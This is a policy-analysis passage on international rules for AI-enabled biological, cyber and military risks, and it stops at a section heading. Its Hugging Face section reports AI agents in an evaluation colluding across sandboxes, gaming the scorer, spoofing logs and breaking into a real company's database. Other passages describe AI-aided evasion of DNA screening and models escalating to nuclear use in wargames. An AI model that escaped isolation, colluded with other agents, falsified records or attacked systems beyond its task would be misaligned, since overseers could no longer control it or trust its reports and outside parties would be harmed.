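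Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this weakness with open-source design software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. They generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through the screening programs that suppliers use, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. Thousands got through. The team then developed patches with four DNA synthesis companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by one of the researchers. In a second trial, the patched programs caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, the trade publication GlobalSpec reports.

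The missing 3% is hard to interpret because the sequences were computer predictions, and nobody knows how many would have worked as real proteins. The repair is encouraging because a small group of companies made it without a treaty, but it may not last. Chan and colleagues describe a newer set of tests in which every AI agent beat the median human expert at tasks that included evading this kind of screening. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, so they don't have to order it.

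Government rules have not kept up even in the United States. A 2024 policy called for sellers of genetic material to check their customers. President Trump ordered a replacement by August 2025, but a year later it had not appeared, according to *США усиливают биобезопасность из-за риска применения ИИ для создания патогенов* (2026) ("The US is strengthening biosecurity over the risk of AI-made pathogens"), a Russian summary of reporting by The Washington Post. The White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Joe Biden's presidency. According to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, the small group that remained in August 2026 included a junior fellow without access to classified information, a part-time employee of the RAND research organisation, two CIA employees and an Air Force doctor.

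### What the Convention bans and how little stands behind it

Members of the BWC promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this a general-purpose criterion. The treaty has no list of banned agents, so the same vial can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans the use of biological weapons.

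Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, consider this definition future-proof because it depends on intent rather than on any particular technology. The ban covers a virus newly designed by an AI system as fully as it covers anthrax. The drawback is that an inspector would have to judge purpose, which is rarely evident from equipment.

The BWC has no inspectors, whereas the chemical weapons treaty has its own inspectorate. The BWC's Implementation Support Unit has a handful of staff inside the United Nations. At a negotiating session in December 2025, one of the unit's interns kept the live text on the screen up to date. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), one of a series of daily reports from BWC meetings, calls the intern the week's "unsung hero". The session's chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, said the budget "still mirrors a 20th century view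 of biological warfare", according to CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025).

Members report on their own activities to show that they comply. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. Suspicions are common. In its 2025 compliance report, the US State Department said that China's military was using AI in biological research with possible military applications, and raised concerns about Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to The Washington Times (2025). No standing body can investigate such a charge and decide whether it is true.

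Negotiators tried to fix this in the 1990s with a legally binding protocol to verify compliance, but in 2001 the United States refused to support it. The negotiating group worked by consensus, so that refusal stopped the negotiations, although several delegations wanted to continue. Prior notes that governments have worried that inspectors would expose the commercial secrets of drug and biotechnology companies. According to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), some specialists have since come to doubt that real verification is possible, because an observer cannot immediately tell legitimate research from a covert weapons programme.

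The treaty is still useful. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out that biological weapons never became widespread in the way many commentators feared, and gives the convention much of the credit. The stigma against these weapons restrains states even without inspectors, though it does much less to restrain a sect that hopes for a catastrophe.

### The working group's last week

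Members review the convention about every five years. At the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, they returned to verification and set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group hoped to finish in December 2025, but by then it had agreed on only about half of its draft report. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group's last five working days run from 7 to 11 December 2026. A meeting of all members the following week is due to set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, in 2027.

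The percentage overstates how close success is, because agreement on each paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. In August the chair had to set aside the questions of economic sanctions, the annual meeting's role and whether new bodies would need consensus for their decisions. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and the United States questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification. Iran and the United States both asked for more time on one proposal.

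Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about December but warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Some delegates have begun to ask whether to move the work to another forum, such as the Geneva Protocol.

If the talks succeed, they will create two mechanisms, one to advise members on science and technology and another to organise help for poorer countries. The convention lacks a regular way for governments to follow how AI is affecting biology, and the first mechanism could provide one. The draft described in December 2025 proposed a further working group to develop verification measures, so the best likely outcome on verification after four years of talks is an agreement to continue them.

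### What became of Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025 Trump surprised the UN General Assembly by promising to lead an effort to enforce the BWC through "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This sounded like a reversal, since the United States had stopped the 2001 protocol. Russia called the idea "brilliant". Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought AI would not solve verification but urged diplomats to use the opportunity anyway, for example by steering Trump's interest towards American AI tools that help poorer members with their reports.

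Very little followed. In a statement to a General Assembly committee that October, the United States (2025) promised to strengthen the convention with modern tools. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, found no document that explained the plan, and the US delegation submitted no working paper to the December talks. Instead, it held a lunchtime event titled *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025). In a speech there, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed ways in which AI might help, such as filling in members' reports and improving the screening of DNA orders. He discussed verification itself only in the final paragraph and did not connect it to AI.

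The idea faces a more basic problem than neglect, because the convention's members have not agreed to a verification regime. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that software could help them collect and compare information but cannot create such a regime without their agreement. A program might detect that a country's published research and purchases do not match its official reports. Inspectors would then need the right to visit and ask why, which governments have refused to grant since 2001. Russia and China would also have to trust a system that an American company had probably trained.

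### Lewis's objection

James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks that proposals for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons are "disconnected from reality". Lewis says the parties to a deal must see the same threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that it calls for joint action. He sees no sign that Russia or China wants serious talks with Washington. The talks would also have to stay small, which rules out starting at the United Nations. China might join only to slow American progress, much as it used to propose arms limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

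Lewis adds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because a germ may also infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. The weapons are also hard to control without restricting ordinary industry. Earlier efforts even considered limits on breweries, since brewing equipment can be used to grow pathogens.

Much of this is persuasive, especially on verification. But the claim about use fits states better than terrorists, who may not care whom they infect. Lewis mentions only two attacks, in a salad bar and a subway car, and leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five. The weapons are also not easy for everyone to make. Hong's novices mostly failed at far simpler work, but AI might reduce that difficulty.

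Washington and Beijing could start with something much smaller than an arms treaty. Goldsmith, a governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that both countries have an interest in managing the biological risks of open models, since an epidemic would threaten either of them. They could agree to require DNA suppliers on their territory to screen orders and developers to test models for dangerous biological abilities before publishing the weights. Neither promise requires judging the other government's intentions. Screening is also fairly easy to check, because an auditor can place test orders and see which ones a supplier fills.

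Nathan Paxton, who wrote the NTI article, gives a reason not to wait for trust to develop. Governments tend to assume the worst of their rivals, so China may see American efforts to lock it out of advanced AI as a threat, and could come to suspect American biology as well. Lewis wrote in August 2026, before Trump and Xi agreed on their hotline for AI incidents. The hotline is modest, but it shows that the two sides will discuss some AI dangers. Lewis is probably right that a comprehensive treaty is out of reach for now, but too quick to dismiss a narrow bargain.

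### Developers and lone attackers

Even with inspectors, the BWC would bind only states, not the companies that train AI models. A model is also not a biological agent, a toxin or a device for delivering one. The general-purpose wording is little help, because the developer of a chatbot or a protein-design tool nearly always has a peaceful purpose. The convention also forbids members from transferring biological weapons to anyone, or helping other states and international organisations get them. Publishing the weights of a general model is hard to fit under either prohibition.

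Each member must also prohibit and prevent biological weapons on its own territory, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires all UN members to outlaw them for non-state actors. A government could use that duty as grounds to regulate AI developers or DNA suppliers, but the convention doesn't require this, and nobody checks whether governments have done it. A country with strict rules therefore remains exposed to foreign suppliers that don't screen orders and to AI models that foreign companies release without safeguards. Export controls, which the informal Australia Group coordinates, work far better on materials and equipment that cross a border than on files that anyone can download.

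Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could increase the biological threat, particularly from non-state actors. Police can stop such an attacker only if they learn of the plan, and someone who uses a downloaded model sends no requests that a company could notice. An attack might also look like a natural outbreak at first. When someone posted the anthrax letters in 2001, the United States had belonged to the convention for 26 years and had already made it a crime to produce biological weapons. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, where the convention permits work with anthrax for protective research.

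## Cyber threats and the United Nations rules for cyberspace

Governments have a ban on biological weapons that they cannot verify, but no ban on hacking tools. For cyberspace, they have a list of voluntary norms from 2015, a United Nations forum that began work in 2026, and two treaties on cybercrime. The diplomats who wrote the norms and treaties mostly had in mind human attackers who worked for a government or a gang and meant to do harm. In July 2026, however, hundreds of AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

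### How AI changes attack and defence

Breaking into a company's network is mostly patient, repetitive work. Attackers look for a way in, collect passwords, move from machine to machine, and steal or break something. Few people could do this well, which used to limit the number of attacks. In April 2026, British ministers warned businesses that this limit was disappearing because new models could find software flaws and write code to exploit them without human expertise, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*.

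A model also works faster than a person, and an attacker can run many copies at once. AI agents, models that use software tools and choose their own next steps, can work for hours without further instructions. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors much more than it changes their goals.

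Most break-ins still begin in familiar ways. At large organisations, 88% of incidents started with phishing, misused accounts, or weaknesses in public-facing applications and remote services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, which covers the NCSC's annual review. AI lets attackers search for these openings with less effort.

Defenders can use the same models. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive'* reports that Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser with help from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, after an older model had found 22 in an earlier version. Two British pilots used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

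In the short run, AI probably helps well-staffed software companies more than it helps the organisations that use their products. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", which may be true for a browser that updates itself. But energy companies run old control systems that were not designed for the internet, and some are hard to patch. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts customers who are slow to install it at greater risk.

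### What the newest tests found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Its older results are now mainly useful as history. The older results below come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), and from a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). The December 2026 scores come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

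| Date | Task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 (history) | Short tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | Just over 10% success |
| December 2025 (history) | Tasks at the same level | 50% success |
| May 2026 (history) | The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, undefended network | Claude Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 (history) | The Last Ones, attempted by China's Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
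| December 2026 | Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra solved 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

AISI also tracked the length of tasks that models could complete alone, measured by how long an expert would need. It estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. At the first rate, the length would grow almost threefold in a year, and at the second, almost sixfold. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, performing so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely.

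Models solved AISI's Zero Energy cyber range sooner than expected. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates a company that does sensitive research, and the testers gave the models nothing but the objective of gaining administrative control of its research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and built their own tools, which models had not done on any earlier AISI range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

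The result has limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a set-up error let them start further inside the network than intended, though without login details. Automated software protected the machines, but there was no security team to notice an intruder and respond. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

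The lack of a security team may be the most important of these limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and a mobile device. But it scored 52% at evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model, and solved none of the hardest challenges. A watchful defender may therefore still have a good chance against it.

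Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes the argument that Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos' abilities, since GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. It was reasonable to doubt a company's claims about its own product, but that doubt applies less to government tests of a different company's models.

Open-weight models make these abilities harder to contain. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best of them in July 2026 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The gap with the strongest models was larger. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Haigh expects open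 models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service. Two months later, its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a spying operation that people had run largely through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The operation targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the attackers used the agent to automate 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

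If Anthropic is right, this was deliberate use by a state. China already had skilled hackers, so the AI probably helped more by doing their routine work across many targets than by teaching them anything. The attribution rests on Anthropic's reading of its own records, and Beijing has repeatedly denied similar accusations, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*.

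### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents attacked Hugging Face without orders from any government. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in separate sandboxes that should have kept them apart. The agents found a way to exchange messages, planned the attack, and reached Hugging Face's production database.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days on an unsanctioned "message board". A summary of the same title by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to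 cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises METR's other figures. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their apparent aim was to learn how the scoring program worked. In 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, the record was spoofed. That is bad news for anyone who hopes to verify an AI agreement by reading logs, because even the company that owns the computers may not be able to trust them.

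A private company caused the break-in by accident, but government laboratories can have such accidents too. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an attack through the software supply chain. Under international law, a state is normally responsible for the conduct of its agencies, but it is unclear how this applies when an agency's software acts against the agency's instructions.

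### Who is bound, and by what

The UN norms and the new UN forum concern what states do to one another in cyberspace, while the two treaties require states to punish certain crimes.

| Rules | Whom they bind | What they forbid | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN norms, 2015 | Nobody legally; they address all UN members | Intentional damage to critical infrastructure, among other acts | Nobody |
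| UN Global Mechanism, 2026 | Nobody legally | Nothing new; states discuss the existing rules | Nobody |
| Budapest Convention, 2001 | 82 parties | Listed crimes, such as unauthorised access, through national law | A committee of the parties |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime, 2024 | States that ratify it, after the 40th ratification | A similar list of crimes, also through national law | A conference of the parties, once the treaty is in force |

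Experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on the 11 norms in 2015, and the General Assembly endorsed them. Under the norms, states should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law, attack another country's computer emergency teams, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. States should also try to stop malicious tools from spreading. Victims can appeal to the norms as a shared standard, and it helps that rival states wrote them together. But the norms are voluntary, and no UN official investigates breaches.

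Diplomats took another decade to agree on a permanent forum. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, traces it to a report that a UN working group adopted by consensus in July 2025, after four years of effort. The forum, usually called the Global Mechanism, covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures and help for countries with fewer resources. It will hold a review conference every five years, according to Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*.

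The Global Mechanism started slowly. Iran and Russia asked for changes to the agenda at the organisational session, which ended without agreement on it, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. At the first substantive session, in July 2026, Russia called for legally binding agreements while the EU promoted practical cooperation, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian association. Global Partners Digital (2026), an advocacy group, warned that the consensus rule could slow progress and weaken the results if members read it as requiring unanimity. The forum's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December, the same five days as the last session of the biological weapons working group.

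The cybercrime treaties create legal duties. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention requires its parties to criminalize certain acts and to help one another with evidence. It had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). They include the United States but not China or Russia.

Russia first proposed the newer UN treaty, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime*. The United States did not sign there and said it was still reviewing the text, The Record reported. India and Norway signed in September 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Ratification has been slower. Vietnam was still among the first three countries to ratify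 when it did so in April 2026, according to VOV World's *Vietnam deposits instrument of ratification of cybercrime convention with UN*.

No cybercrime treaty therefore binds both the United States and China. Even if one did, it would mainly be useful against criminals. A gang that uses an AI agent to break into a hospital's network commits the same crime as one that does it by hand, and foreign police can help gather the evidence. The treaties work much less well when the attacker is a government. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking, and none has stood trial.

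Existing international rules also fit the Hugging Face incident poorly. The Budapest Convention defines illegal access as an intentional act by a person, and OpenAI's staff had not asked the agents to attack anyone. The UN norms offer no better remedy, because OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States and no state had acted against another.

### Why the rules fail on AI attacks

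All of these rules depend on knowing who carried out an attack. At the end of November 2026, an AI-assisted attack took down many of the British welfare ministry's online services. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that on the fifth day the government had still not announced who was responsible. Five days is not long for an investigation, but in that time GPT-6.2 Astra could typically have solved Zero Energy seven times.

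An intrusion could also come from AI agents acting without orders. A foreign ministry that found hundreds of coordinated intruders on its network would probably suspect a rival state, although the cause might be a company's laboratory test that had gone wrong. A prompt warning from the company's government could prevent a bad mistake, but the crime treaties don't require one.

Espionage is even harder to address, because governments have never agreed to give it up. International law contains no general ban on spying, though lawyers disagree about whether some operations violate another state's sovereignty. The Chinese campaign, as Anthropic described it, broke the victims' national laws, but it might not have broken any of the 11 norms if the intruders only copied information. An intruder who can copy files can often delete them too, so the victim can't be sure the intruder is only spying.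 This uncertainty is most dangerous in nuclear command systems.

One partial exception is the September 2015 agreement between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. The deal did not cover ordinary spying on governments and armies, and American officials later accused China of breaking it. It suggests that the two countries can agree on narrow limits in cyberspace, but that such promises may not last without a way to check compliance.

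Rules on hacking tools are also hard to apply to AI models. The Budapest Convention covers programs "designed or adapted primarily" for committing computer crimes, and it exempts authorised security testing. That definition fits a password-stealing program but hardly fits a general-purpose model that writes software for millions of people and also finds flaws. Such a model is also not clearly one of the malicious tools that states should contain under the UN norms. A broader ban would apply to Mozilla as well as to criminals unless it depended on who was using the model and why, which nobody can check once the weights are public.

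The drafting of rules would matter less if governments wanted to give up their offensive cyber capabilities. Most governments gave up biological weapons partly because armies found them unreliable, but intelligence services hack every day. The NCSC says that China "highly likely has the intent" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure and is best placed to do so. The NCSC's parent agency, GCHQ, also carries out offensive cyber operations. In the United States, Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls for the country to "create and sustain cyber overmatch", meaning a lasting lead over its rivals. Booz Allen is a defence contractor and would profit from that policy, but many officials already agree with it. A state that plans to use its best AI model against a rival has little reason to let that rival's inspectors examine it.

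### The American order of June 2026

A government can act quickly when it does not need anyone else's agreement. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter under its export control powers. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported.

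The government cited national security. To make sure it complied, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, including Americans, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes. The Commerce Department later authorised release to specific trusted partners. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026).

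Unlike the UN rules, the order named particular models, put a legal duty on the company that controlled them and took effect the same day. But it worked only because Anthropic was an American company that kept its model weights private. It did not restrict Chinese models, and if AISI's estimate of the gap holds, a longer ban might have delayed foreign attackers by only four to seven months. Foreign defenders, the people most likely to obey the rules, also lost access.

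The US government was not obliged to consult other governments before imposing or lifting the order. Later in 2026 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that technology built abroad was shaping his country's security and called this "a question of democratic power". By then AISI had regained access to major American models before their release, but no treaty entitled Britain to that access.

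## Military AI and the talks on human control

Civilian lists of AI dangers mostly leave out armed forces, so governments discuss military AI in separate talks. Nearly all of these governments say they support human control, the principle that people, not machines, decide on the use of force, but they have not agreed on a definition. Armies also use AI for very different jobs. It can help handle nuclear warnings and orders, let a weapon pick and attack targets by itself, or advise the officers who choose targets. A rule written for one use may not affect the others.

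### Nuclear command and early warning

Nuclear-armed states watch for incoming missiles with satellites and radar, and send warnings and orders through networks called nuclear command, control and communications. AI could sort the sensor data faster than people can. Speed matters because a missile fired from another continent arrives in about half an hour, leaving a leader only part of that time to decide.

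An error could start a war in a few steps. A sensor picks up something unusual, and software trained to recognise missile launches classifies it as an attack. Officers cannot trace how the software reached its answer, so they pass the warning up to the country's leader. The leader must then either wait and risk losing the country's missiles on the ground, or fire at an enemy that has not attacked.

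False alarms of nuclear attack have happened without AI. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. A modern AI system might make fewer such mistakes. But nobody has fired nuclear missiles at a nuclear-armed state, so developers have to train their software on simulated attacks and can't be sure how it would handle a real one.

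Someone could also attack the warning network itself. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a case in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other government attacked. The AI might have malfunctioned or exceeded its instructions, but if the victim concluded that its rival was trying to blind it before a nuclear strike, it might launch while it still could.

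### Weapons that choose their own targets

Once a person switches on a lethal autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further approval. It compares what its sensors detect with a stored description, such as the shape or heat of a tank, and fires if they match. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activated it may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A drone whose pilot picks each target is not autonomous in this sense, and some autonomous weapons use no AI.

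Suppose a country sends autonomous drones to patrol a disputed strait and attack missile boats. A rival's coastguard ship matches the description, and a drone sinks it, killing the crew. The rival's navy cannot tell whether the attack was ordered or caused by a software error, and it fires on the drones' base. If both sides also use automatic defences, they could exchange fire several times before a senior officer on either side learns that the first attack was a mistake. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Rajan, 2025) lists this kind of unanticipated escalation among the risks of AI-powered weapons, along with poor reliability in unfamiliar environments.

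There is little public evidence about how autonomous weapons have been used. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that drones there had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operators, but it did not establish that any had killed someone in that mode. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armies in a few conflict zones have since used drones that can strike independently, though not widely. Outside observers usually can't tell whether a person or a program chose a target, because the physical damage looks the same.

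### Systems that advise commanders

Other software analyses intelligence and proposes targets but leaves the decision to an officer. The best-documented case comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, although an internal check had found the system wrong in roughly 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examined every target independently.

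AI targeting has spread since then. According to The Straits Times, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran. Chen had reasons to stress an adversary's use of AI, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres also told the Security Council in November that current wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

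An officer's approval is a weak safeguard if the officer has little time and no independent information. People also tend to let machines think for them, which Kahn (2025) calls cognitive offloading in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in the Gulf classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

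That error stayed between allies, but bad advice to rival militaries could lead each side to escalate. A program's intelligence summary might describe an enemy exercise as likely preparation for an invasion, leading a general to put troops on alert. The enemy's software might then classify the alert as preparation for an attack, and the enemy's commanders might mobilise, which would seem to confirm the original warning. People would have made every decision, and each decision would have looked cautious at the time.

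### A wargame between language models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear-armed states in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. The scenarios included border disputes, competition for resources and threats to a government's survival. On each turn, a model could announce one intention and then choose a different action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also added accidents that made some actions more severe than the model had chosen.

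In 95% of the games, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Large-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

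These results are a poor forecast of a real war. There were only twenty-one games, and people did not play the same ones for comparison, so the scenarios may explain the use of nuclear weapons as much as the models do. The models may also have treated the exercise as a game to win. They are now several generations old, and no government is known to have given a chatbot authority to launch anything. The experiment is more relevant to AI advisers. A staff officer who asks a model for options in a crisis should know that models like these rarely treated nuclear use as unthinkable.

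### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

The presidents of the United States and China have made two statements about human control. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should retain control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was a step forward because China had previously avoided such commitments with Washington. But the principle concerns the decision to fire and does not rule out AI in the satellites, radar and software used to detect an attack, where the fault lay in the 1983 false alarm. In February 2026, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the statement an important point of convergence, even though both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

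Donald Trump and Xi appeared to go further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

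However, Bessent went on to describe the agreement more narrowly. He said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. A promise about major operations might cover only the order to start a war, which no government was planning to leave to software, whereas a promise about every military decision would also cover a single drone strike.

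The Chinese account is even vaguer. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper relaying the official news agency, reported Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. It did not mention military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, but they could apply equally well to civilian AI such as chatbots. Xi was also describing what the two countries should do, whereas Bessent described something they had agreed.

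Bessent may have accurately described what the presidents said, but their understanding exists only in separate summaries, so neither government has agreed wording to hold the other to. The understanding is best treated as a sign of willingness to talk about military AI.

### How two armies can both claim human control

Even a signed agreement might not settle how much control humans must keep. Two countries, A and B, could both promise to keep humans in control, and each send 50 drones against an enemy tank force. In country A, an officer watches the video from each drone and approves every shot. In country B, an officer draws a box ten kilometres wide on a map, orders the drones to destroy any armoured vehicle inside it during the next six hours, and turns to other work.

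In the fourth hour, a farmer drives a large tracked excavator into the box. Country A's officer has a chance to notice the mistake, but country B's officer learns of it only afterwards, if at all. Both governments can still truthfully say that a human decided to use force, set the limits and remains responsible. Both also satisfy the narrower version of Bessent's account, because a person launched the operation.

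Governments have taken care to keep this freedom. At a United Nations meeting in September 2026, Russia supported human control but said that states should decide what form it takes, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Turkey said that human control should not mean constant, direct control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript from the same month. This has some logic, because a missile-defence system that waits for approval of each shot may fire too late. But an exception for missile defence could easily grow to include country B's six-hour box.

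### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

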